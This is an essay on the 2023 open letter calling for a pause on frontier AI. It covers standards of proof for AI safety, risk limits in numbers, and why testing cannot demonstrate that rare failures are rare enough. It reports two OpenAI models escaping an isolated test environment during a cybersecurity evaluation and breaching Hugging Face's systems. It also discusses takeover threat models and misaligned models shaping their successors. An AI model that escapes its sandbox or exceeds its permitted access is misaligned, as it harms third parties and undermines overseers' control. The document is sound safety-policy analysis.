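# Proving AI safe beyond reasonable doubt, and slowing frontier AI without pausing all AI development

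## What the 2023 open letter asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on March 22, 2023, asked artificial intelligence (AI) developers to stop training their most capable systems for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules. The institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It published the letter eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Two ideas from one short passage remain relevant. One is that AI developers should work under rules that make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The other is that the world can slow work on the most advanced AI without pausing AI development as a whole.

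According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff drafted the letter with advice from AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and from the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. They included the businessman Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. News of the letter got out early, and someone maliciously added the names of people who had not signed, so the institute tightened its checks. The institute counted 27,565 signatures by May 5, 2023, and the total on its website later reached 31,810.

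The letter asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and if the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, rules for building and testing advanced AI that keep its risks acceptably low. Outside experts would audit the protocols and oversee their use.

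The signatories made this request because they believed that laboratories were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". They held that developers should build powerful AI only once they have good grounds to expect positive effects and manageable risks, and that larger possible effects require stronger grounds. They also argued that the time had come for two measures that OpenAI had said might be important "at some point": independent review before training new systems, and limits on how fast the most advanced projects increase their computing power.

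The signatories also claimed precedents, such as the pauses on human cloning and on modifying human embryos. The institute's FAQ cites a closer one, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Biologists had halted certain experiments over safety fears, and at Asilomar they banned some and wrote rules under which the rest then went ahead. The institute hoped for roughly the same outcome in AI, although the biologists did not have to promise safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

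### Two claims in one paragraph

The passage on protocols contains a claim about proof and a claim about scope, and readers easily run them together.

The signatories wanted the protocols to guarantee, beyond a reasonable doubt, the safety of any system that complies with them. Such protocols would have to cover every system that developers later build under them, including systems more capable than any that existed when the experts wrote the protocols, whereas a test result covers only one model. The signatories did not specify which harm to rule out, what probability of it they would accept, or who would judge. Their only explanation was a footnote about "unreasonable safety risk", a phrase from a different standard.

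The 2023 open letter asked for a step back from the race toward "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", not "a pause on AI development in general".

Neither claim depends on the other. A government could demand strict proof of safety from every AI product without pausing anything, or cap the training of the largest models until a fixed date without asking for proof. The letter links the two for a practical reason, which is that a pause gives experts time to write the protocols. If no protocol can meet the standard of proof, a slowdown might still be worth having for other reasons. If a slowdown turns out to be unworkable, someone must still decide what developers have to show before they go ahead.

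Nine days after the letter, the institute explained the pause's intended scope in its FAQ. The pause would apply to "a very small pool of actors", the few companies able to train systems more powerful than GPT-4. It would not stop other AI research or affect systems already on the market. OpenAI could have kept selling access to GPT-4, and a university group could have kept training a small model to read X-rays.

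A rule like this needs a way to tell which systems are "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It wrote that most researchers regard this total as a good proxy for how powerful a model is, so the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. A developer can also estimate compute before a run begins, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities.

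The proxy is imperfect, though. The letter said "more powerful than GPT-4", while the FAQ at one point says "larger than GPT-4", and a model can be one without being the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, attributes a growing share of recent gains to refinements after the main training stage and to extra computing power when a model is used. A threshold on the main training run alone would miss much of the improvement from these sources.

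The signatories also wanted laboratories to shift their research towards making existing state-of-the-art systems more accurate, easier to interpret, more robust and better aligned, meaning that the systems do what their developers intend. Staff at the leading companies would therefore have kept working on very capable models. At the same time, the signatories wanted developers and policymakers to speed up work on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, a system of audits, legal liability for harm and public funding for safety research. The institute conceded in its FAQ that this governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A year later, in *The Pause Letter*, its executive director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024), argued that society does not need vastly more powerful systems to get the benefits of AI in medicine and science, and should invest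 in controllable systems for specific problems.

### How developers make a frontier model

The signatories singled out "black-box models with emergent capabilities" because of how companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

Such a model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Programmers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, and they run it on an enormous number of examples. They do not write rules that tell the network how to translate a sentence or fix a bug.

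Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, and a language model learns to predict what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

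Developers then refine the model, mainly through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring process rewards good ones and penalizes bad ones, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. Developers alternate this training with testing until the model meets their specifications. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is why the institute could speak of so few actors.

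The finished model is a "black box" in the sense that its developers can inspect every weight but cannot tell from these billions of numbers what the model will do in a new situation, or why it did what it did in an old one. With ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace a fault to a line of code someone wrote. Researchers have made some progress in interpreting neural networks since 2023, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

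In 2023, "emergent capabilities" meant abilities that appeared in larger models although nobody had specifically trained for them or foreseen them from the behavior of smaller ones. The institute called the training runs "experiments" partly for this reason. Aguirre wrote that the people who build these systems do not know what capabilities or risks the next generation will have, only that they will be greater. The 2026 report makes the point more mildly, saying that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably", and adds that a model's pre-release test results do not reliably predict its real-world risks.

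This matters for the claim about proof because the experts who write a protocol have to guard against behavior they cannot list in advance, in systems whose inner workings they cannot interpret.

### The six-month objection

Some people who took the dangers of AI very seriously refused to sign because they did not believe any audit or protocol could show a future AI system to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. They thought signing would commit them to saying otherwise.

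One critic in the online debate over the letter considered what could go wrong if the campaign succeeded. The companies might pause, agree on some protocols and announce that systems built under them are safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If a signatory then objected that no such protocols exist, the companies could fairly ask why that person had signed a letter saying that experts could find them within six months. People would then have little reason to trust the signatory's public statements.

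The reply was that the critic had misread the letter, which called for a pause of *at least* six months. Someone who doubts that the protocols can be found could therefore sign in support of a pause with no fixed end. The critic conceded the point but still did not sign, mainly out of distrust of the clause inviting governments to step in.

The reply answers the charge of a false promise, but it also makes the letter more radical than its headline. If the pause lasts until the protocols are ready, and nobody knows how to write protocols that meet the standard, "at least six months" could mean decades. The signatories never said whether the pause should end after a set time or only once safety had been proven.

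Another participant in the same debate proposed making the standard easier to meet by accepting evidence that a system is too weak to do serious harm. Experts can perhaps already show this, even though they cannot yet show that a strong system is well-behaved. This evidence gets harder to produce as models improve.

### From the letter to 2026

No company paused in response to the letter. A year later, Aguirre wrote that companies had if anything sped up, making vast investments in the infrastructure for training larger systems. But by the summer of 2026, people inside the leading companies were urging a slowdown, in large part because of what AI models were doing inside those companies.

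Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, before or without a public release. Outsiders know little about it. A law that applied only when a product goes on sale would not cover it, but a limit on training, like the one the 2023 letter asked for, takes effect before a company has a new model to use.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Nobody had told the models to attack the company. This was a concrete case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers did not intend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,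 said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This pause involved a single developer and came after an accident.

The other worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. People still chose which problems to work on, and the company wrote that "we are not there yet", defining recursive self-improvement as a system designing its own successor with no human help. Misalignment makes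 recursive self-improvement more dangerous, because a model with unintended aims could influence the next model while people are checking less of the work.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing down, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours.

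Amodei thought the pause that the signatories asked for in 2023 "made little sense" at the time because developers would have had nothing useful to do with it. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but it is weaker against the rest of the letter, because regulators, audits and the tracking of computing power did not have to wait for more capable models. More than three years later, the 1,200 employees, including Amodei, wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

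Like the letter, Amodei's proposed slowdown would not pause all AI development. It is less restrictive than the letter's pause because companies would keep training frontier models, but more slowly. His standard of proof is also lower. Companies should take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI very small, though never zero.

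## What "beyond reasonable doubt" would mean for AI risk

Amodei hopes to make the risks of AI very small, though never zero. The phrase "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" conflates two things that this goal leaves open. One is the risk limit, which is the highest probability of a stated harm, over a stated time, that people will accept. The other is the standard of proof, which is how confident a developer must be that the risk is within that limit before going ahead.

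The size of a risk is a separate question from how well it has been established. Someone playing Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers knows the risk exactly, and it is far too high. A driver on a new bridge that no engineer has inspected probably faces a very low risk, but nobody has shown this. Likewise, a developer might establish beyond dispute that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and the model should then stay switched off because that risk is too high.

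A footnote in the 2023 letter, which the Future of Life Institute published, confuses the two quantities. It says "Ample legal precedent exists" and cites a principle of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". An unreasonable risk is one that is too high, so the OECD phrase concerns the risk limit and doesn't specify how sure anyone must be that a system is under it. The confusion probably arose because both standards refer to reasonableness, though the criminal standard applies it to doubt and the OECD principle to risk.

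The principle does not set much of a limit either. It is a recommendation to governments, and the commentary in OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* refers readers to existing law. For instance, consumer protection rules already identify unreasonable safety risks, and governments have to work out how far those rules apply to AI. The OECD (2024) later added security risks to the wording but did not add a numerical limit.

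The letter's demand that confidence "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects" is more useful, because the criminal standard is the same for shoplifting and murder. Under the letter's standard, the developers of a chess program would need little evidence of safety, while the developers of a model that could help someone design a pathogen would need a great deal.

### What courts mean by the phrase

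*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey of judges, describes the three main standards of proof in American courts. The standard is stricter when a wrong decision would do more harm. In an ordinary civil case, where only money is at stake, the winning side needs a "preponderance of the evidence", which means that its claim is more likely true than not. More serious civil decisions, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, require "clear and convincing evidence". In a criminal case, where the defendant may lose their liberty, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

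Courts express these standards in words, but between 2007 and 2012 researchers asked 124 judges, nearly all of them from state trial courts, to express them as percentages. On average, the judges put preponderance at 54.4%, clear and convincing evidence at 73.4% and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 90.1%. A 1982 survey of 195 federal judges had found almost the same average for the criminal standard, 90.3%. Individual judges differed, however. When one federal judge in New York polled the ten judges of his district, their answers for the criminal standard ranged from 76% to 95%.

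Jurors disagree far more. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, played a recorded homicide trial to 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and asked how likely guilt would have to be for them to convict. The jurors' average answer was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.9 among judges who answered a postal survey. Twenty-five jurors required a 10, while eleven would have convicted at 5 or less. The jurors put the civil standard at 7.7, almost the same as their criminal standard.

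Simon and Mahan's findings also bear on the letter's sliding scale. In law, the criminal standard does not vary with the crime, but the jurors' median answer rose from 7.5 out of 10 for petty larceny to 9.5 for murder. The judges' median rose less, from 8.7 to 9.2.

Words convey a standard of proof poorly. In a small survey in the Second Circuit's *Vargas v. Keane* (1996), a federal appeals case, jurors' average threshold ranged from 79.4% to 93.9%, depending on which definition of reasonable doubt they read. According to *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of experiments with jurors, stricter standards led to fewer verdicts for plaintiffs, as intended, when the instructions gave a probability, but not when they defined the standard only in words. Solan, in *Refocusing the Burden of Proof in Criminal Cases*, argues from experiments and linguistic analysis that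 "clear and convincing" is in practice harder to satisfy than "beyond a reasonable doubt", the reverse of what lawyers suppose.

Many judges nevertheless dislike numbers. In a 2004 robbery case in Washington, D.C., the only evidence against a juvenile came from a victim who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The appeals court threw out the finding of guilt, partly because the judges in Simon and Mahan's study had wanted a higher probability than that. A dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". In an earlier case, Judge Richard Posner wrote that numerical probabilities help in investment, gambling and scientific research but probably not in a jury room. AI risk looks closer to the fields on Posner's list, although there is no record of past AI catastrophes like the long records of outcomes that gamblers and investors have.

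If AI developers applied the criminal standard at the judges' average, they could release a system with a 10% chance of being unsafe. That is a lot of doubt, particularly over many decisions. If developers released ten systems, each with an independent 90% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten were safe would be 35%. Courts can accept this standard because most mistakes harm a few people and an appeal can sometimes correct them, as it did in the robbery case. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

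### How safety regulators phrase it

Before US nuclear regulators renew a plant's license, they want "reasonable assurance", rather than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, that the plant will keep meeting its safety requirements as it ages. The meaning of that phrase was disputed when the operator of Oyster Creek in New Jersey, then the country's oldest operating commercial nuclear plant, applied to run it for another 20 years. Leaking water had corroded the steel shell around the reactor in the 1980s, and local groups wanted the operator to show with 95% confidence that the shell was still thick enough.

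The commissioners refused in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's order *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC* (2009), writing that reasonable assurance does not mean 95% "(or any other percent)" confidence. It depends on technical judgment and on compliance with the regulations, and the operator has to show compliance only by a preponderance of the evidence. The groups appealed to the Third Circuit and lost in *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011).

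For a nuclear reactor, "more likely than not" is a stricter standard than it sounds because the safety limit itself is strict. The shell had to withstand twice the stress of an imagined accident in which an earthquake strikes while the cavity above the reactor is full of water. Engineers calculated that an average thickness of 0.736 inches would be enough. The lowest average the operator measured was 0.800 inches, a margin of 0.064 inches. According to *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, an older law journal article, the commission's rules already reflect its view of what cost is acceptable given the benefits and risks, so complying with them creates a presumption of reasonable assurance.

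An AI regulator could not yet copy this arrangement. It works at Oyster Creek because engineers know how steel buckles, can measure the shell's thickness with ultrasound, and can require twice the strength they expect it to need. Nobody has found a measurable property of an AI model that predicts its safety the way thickness predicts whether the shell will buckle. Without one, a regulator cannot set a strict limit and then accept weaker proof that the limit has been met.

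The US rule for food additives puts more weight on scientists' confidence. Under *§ 170.3 Definitions* in the federal regulations (eCFR), an additive is safe if there is "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that it is not harmful under the conditions of its intended use. Lawyers often shorten this to "reasonable certainty of no harm". The scientists must consider how much of the additive people will probably eat, its combined effect with related substances in the diet, and the safety factors experts consider appropriate.

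This definition specifies whose certainty counts, which the letter's signatories did not. The rule about related substances also has a counterpart in AI, since several companies build similar models and the public bears the combined risk. But intended use is a poor guide to the risks of AI. Nobody intended OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, so a developer who had studied only their intended use would have missed that danger.

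### How sure is sure enough

Lawyers' intuition that more harmful mistakes call for stronger proof has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a system is either safe or unsafe, and let p be the probability that it is safe. If the developer goes ahead and the system is unsafe, the loss is L. If the developer waits and the system is safe, the loss is B, the benefit people miss because of the delay.

Going ahead does harm only if the system is unsafe, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. Waiting is a mistake only if the system is safe, so its expected loss is p × B. Going ahead is the better choice when (1 − p) × L is smaller than p × B, which rearranges to

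p > L / (L + B).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the civil standard. If wrongly going ahead is ten times as bad as wrongly waiting, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. This is close to the judges' figure for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and it matches the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If wrongly going ahead is a million times as bad, the threshold is 99.9999%, which allows a doubt of about one in a million.

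So the criminal standard suits mistakes roughly ten times as bad as waiting, and is too lax for a system that might kill millions of people.

The confidence a developer needs depends heavily on B, which is easy to get wrong. B is the value lost by delaying, usually much less than the whole value of AI, because a developer who waits a year and then goes ahead still delivers most of the benefits. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy everything AI could ever bring, and a year's delay would lose one thousandth of it. Then L is 1,000 times B, and the developer needs 99.9% confidence. Someone who mistakenly uses the whole value of AI as B will conclude that 50% is enough.

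B still matters, because people die every year of diseases that AI might help cure. A permanent delay would mean losing the whole value of AI, so B depends on what would end the delay.

The formula also assumes that waiting removes the danger. If a year of safety work would only cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, waiting gains 1% of L and is worthwhile only if that exceeds B. If the work achieves nothing, or a less careful company builds the same system in the meantime, waiting may gain nothing, however large L is. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is about this assumption. People who agree on how bad a catastrophe would be can still disagree about whether one company's delay would make it less likely.

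The threshold also depends on who calculates it. A company collects much of the profit from going ahead but would bear only a small part of the loss in a catastrophe, so an honest calculation of its own interests would give it a lower threshold than the public's. At the other extreme, someone who counts the loss of all future generations may find L so large that hardly any evidence could justify going ahead. But that calculation should also include the long-run risks of delay, since a war or a pandemic could strike in the meantime.

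### Why 95% confidence is too little

Every real AI system has some probability of causing a catastrophe, and nobody knows exactly what it is. Proving a system safe therefore requires both a limit on that probability and a standard of proof for showing that the system is below the limit.

Suppose that a regulator sets the limit at one in a million a year. A developer produces evidence that gives 95% confidence that its model meets the limit, a level that many scientists would accept for an ordinary finding. Suppose also that if the evidence is misleading, the annual risk is really 1%. The overall probability of a catastrophe in a year is then

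0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. This is 500 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the developer is wrong. Making the model even safer in the case where the evidence is sound would change almost nothing.

To bring the overall probability down to two in a million, the developer would have to cut the chance that the evidence is misleading to 1 in 10,000, which means being 99.99% confident in it. If the risk in the bad case were 10% a year instead of 1%, the developer would need to be 99.999% confident. These figures are illustrations, but the same pattern holds for any model with a small chance of being very dangerous. Developers learn most by looking for ways their reassuring evidence could be wrong.

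The same arithmetic applies when experts disagree. If nine assessors put the annual risk at 1 in 1,000,000 and the tenth puts it at 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 1,000, almost entirely because of the tenth. A regulator who averages estimates should therefore expect disputes over who is on the panel.

A separate standard of proof is useful in practice, even though a regulator could in principle set only a limit on the overall probability, which already includes the doubt. How much risk people should bear is a political choice, while the strength of the evidence is mostly a technical matter. Two models with the same overall risk may also need different remedies, since one may be dangerous in a way its developers understand and the other may be untested. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, treats "risk analysis" and "risk acceptance determination" as separate steps in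 a sample safety framework for developers.

### Risk limits in numbers

Older industries have had decades to settle on numerical limits on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of a "catastrophic failure condition" per flight hour, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. At that limit, the chance of such a failure over ten million flight hours would be about 1%.

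The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has numerical safety goals, although it would not attach a number to "reasonable assurance". Under the goals it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that an average person living near a plant already faces. That limit is about one in two million a year. The commission uses the goals to guide its rules, but a plant does not have to prove it meets them.

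Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. It considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This duty resembles the L/(L + B) rule because the acceptable risk depends on the cost of lowering it, but the upper limits apply whatever the cost.

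These figures do not apply directly to AI, because they mostly concern deaths that leave the rest of society intact. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction would expose each person to a risk that the British regulator would call broadly acceptable. But it would also mean about 8,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, all from a single possible event that would leave nobody alive to learn from it. A limit for extinction should therefore be stricter than a limit for individual deaths.

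People have proposed much looser limits for AI. One AI safety researcher suggested that an AI company should keep its total existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) below 0.25% over its lifetime. This was a guess at the level where, without outside pressure, going ahead would be roughly acceptable on typical moral views. The researcher mainly considered the harm from delay. About 0.7% of people die each year, including about 0.2% of those under 50 in rich countries, so many people would die during a long wait for AI-driven medicine. Every year also brings some risk of a collapse or an existential disaster from other causes. The researcher weighed these harms against the lives an AI catastrophe would take and the value of keeping humans in control of the future, and had some sympathy for a limit of 1%.

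Under the formula, a limit of 0.25%, or a threshold of 99.75%, is right if a catastrophe would be about 400 times as bad as the delay needed to avoid it. Someone who thinks it would be 10,000 times as bad should want a limit of 0.01%.

If each company had its own limit, ten companies that each used up their 0.25% would together create a risk of about 2.5%. The researcher therefore preferred a single budget of roughly 0.25% to cover the whole industry forever, with each company taking a share. People who start from different assumptions will read the same evidence differently, so it also matters whose estimates count. The researcher proposed, much as food law does, that the estimates should come from safety experts whom AI companies and governments respect. The researcher also thought that companies were unlikely to be able to show that they met the limit if they built AI better than top human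 experts within about four years.

The AI Futures Project used a far higher figure as an example, a roughly 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per company per month. This applies to the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The group assumes that there are three leading companies and that, at full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk of takeover. With regulation based on risk assessments, the US might cut the risk to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

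The arithmetic is roughly right. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If the risk is the same in each, a total risk of 40% allows 0.94% per company-month, because 0.9906 to the 54th power is about 0.6.

But the regulation is supposed to make the period longer. The group estimates that the US could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone. A 30-month period has 90 company-months, so a total risk of 40% allows only 0.57% in each. If a regulator kept the limit at 1% and the companies used all of it, the total risk would reach about 60%. A monthly limit becomes more lenient the longer a slowdown lasts, which is a good reason to cap the total as well.

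The AI Futures Project admits that its figure is enormously high and compares it with the aviation limit. That limit is per hour rather than per month, so the gap is even wider than it looks. A 1% monthly risk is about 14 in a million per hour, which is about 14,000 times the chance of catastrophic failure that US regulators allow for an aircraft. Three companies each running a 1% monthly risk would use up the industry-wide budget of 0.25% in two and a half days.

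The two AI proposals differ so much because the 0.25% limit is an attempt to say what would be acceptable if nobody were racing, while the AI Futures Project based its 1% limit on what the US could achieve during a race. The project would relax that limit if China sped up. Even if a company proved with complete certainty that it met the 1% limit, its AI would not be safe in any ordinary sense.

Any such limit also needs a precise description of the harm. The AI Futures Project points out that a takeover would probably happen in many steps. If a regulator drew the line at a billion deaths, governments might no longer be able to intervene by the time it was crossed. An earlier line, such as a chief executive losing the power to switch off the company's data center, would be more useful but may be harder to agree on.

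Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, has proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of highly advanced AI. It is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of his colleagues worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton later recalled that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Tegmark put the Compton constant for a race to build such AI at over 90%. Judging whether a given constant is acceptable requires a limit, and Compton's three in a million is one candidate. The physicists of 1945 could calculate how fast burning air would lose heat, but AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating the probability of losing control.

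Risk estimates without a theory or a track record behind them can mislead. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, accused NASA of turning engineers' opinions into probabilities while ignoring the historical data. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, this produced absurdly low estimates of risk. An AI company with a product to launch could easily do the same, which is a reason to examine how it arrived at its figure and what the risk would be if its main assumption were false.

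The European Union leaves the choice of limit to the developers. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI). Companies can choose to sign the code to comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must ensure that the large-scale risks from their most advanced models are acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. These criteria are usually capability levels, such as how much a model could help someone make a weapon. The company must leave a safety margin and go ahead only if the model meets the criteria.

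The code has one phrase as strong as the letter's. Signatories will often need to use at least state-of-the-art safety measures unless a less advanced method is enough for the risk to be "conclusively ruled out". This standard of proof applies to the use of less advanced methods. For the decision to go ahead with a model, the code gives no number for either the risk limit or the standard of proof, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different chances of a catastrophe.

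### The objection that zero risk is impossible

None of the standards that people have borrowed for AI requires perfect safety or complete certainty. Judges in Washington, D.C., tell jurors that the prosecution need not prove guilt "beyond all doubt, or to a mathematical or scientific certainty". US food regulators accept that science cannot establish the complete harmlessness of any substance, and they approve additives anyway. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not hold operators to "an absolute standard". In each case officials decide how much risk or doubt is tolerable and then ask for evidence. Critics of strict safety standards often reply that demanding proof of safety amounts to a ban, because nothing is perfectly safe. They are right that nothing is, but their conclusion would follow only if proof of safety had to show perfect safety.

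A better version of the objection is that, even though a limit of one in a million a year is not zero, a law requiring proof that a frontier model meets it would stop frontier development as surely as a ban if no test or argument could provide that proof. This may well be the situation today. It does not make the limit wrong, just as it is not wrong to ask a surgeon to show that an operation is safe when the surgeon cannot. If L really is a million times B, and waiting would help, the right response to missing evidence is to wait or to find better evidence.

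As a third option, developers can reduce what could go wrong, because L depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A company might be unable to reach 99.9999% confidence in a model running thousands of unsupervised agents on the open internet. It might reach 91% for the same model answering questions about tax forms with no access to other systems, and 91% might be enough for that use.

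## What testing can prove about a rare failure

The most direct way to find out how often a model fails is to run it many times and count the failures. This works well for common failures. But a strict risk limit concerns rare ones, and statisticians can calculate how little even a test with no failures proves about those.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and that no trial affects another. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. If testers see no failures in n trials, p may still be above zero, but a large p becomes hard to believe because it would have made a clean record unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p they cannot rule out satisfies

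(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 100 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists use the rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. The result is an upper limit and can be far above the true rate. A drug that never harms the liver would still get a limit of 1 in 1,000 for liver damage after a trial with 3,000 patients.

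Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra trials. The 3 in the 95% formula becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 9.2 for 99.99%. Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million trials takes 3 million clean trials at 95% confidence and 9.2 million at 99.99%. If one failure occurs during testing, the 3 in the 95% formula becomes 4.7, and after two failures it becomes 6.3.

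Three million trials may be feasible if each trial is one question to a chatbot. But a limit such as a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year applies to everything that all of a model's users do with it in that year. To show that the model meets this limit, testers would have to run it about three million times as much as its users will that year. Running many copies at once would save time, but the total amount of testing would stay the same.

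Showing by testing that an AI meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would require running it for 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years.

### What engineers learned from flight software

Aviation engineers ran into this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but one failure would still be too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

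Testers normally repair the faults they find, so one could measure how quickly a program improves and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, to find just the last fault they had to remove.

Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe a military-style command and control system whose total testing time rose almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while its estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.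 A repair can also introduce a worse fault, so testers have to run the repaired program for a long time again to be confident in it.

Another idea was to have three teams write the same program separately and let the computer take a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would have if the failures were independent. For a very reliable system, measuring how often the versions fail together would take as long as testing the whole system. AI companies that use one model to watch another should expect a similar problem, since models with similar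 training may miss the same things.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that someone knows nothing about a program except that it has run for T hours without failing. Under their model of complete prior ignorance, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

T / (T + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Anyone who expects much better odds must have other reasons, such as a very simple design or a long record with similar products.

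Engineers may still be able to build extremely reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini note that American telephone switches had reportedly long met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year. But people learned this by watching many switches in service, and could not have shown it by testing beforehand.

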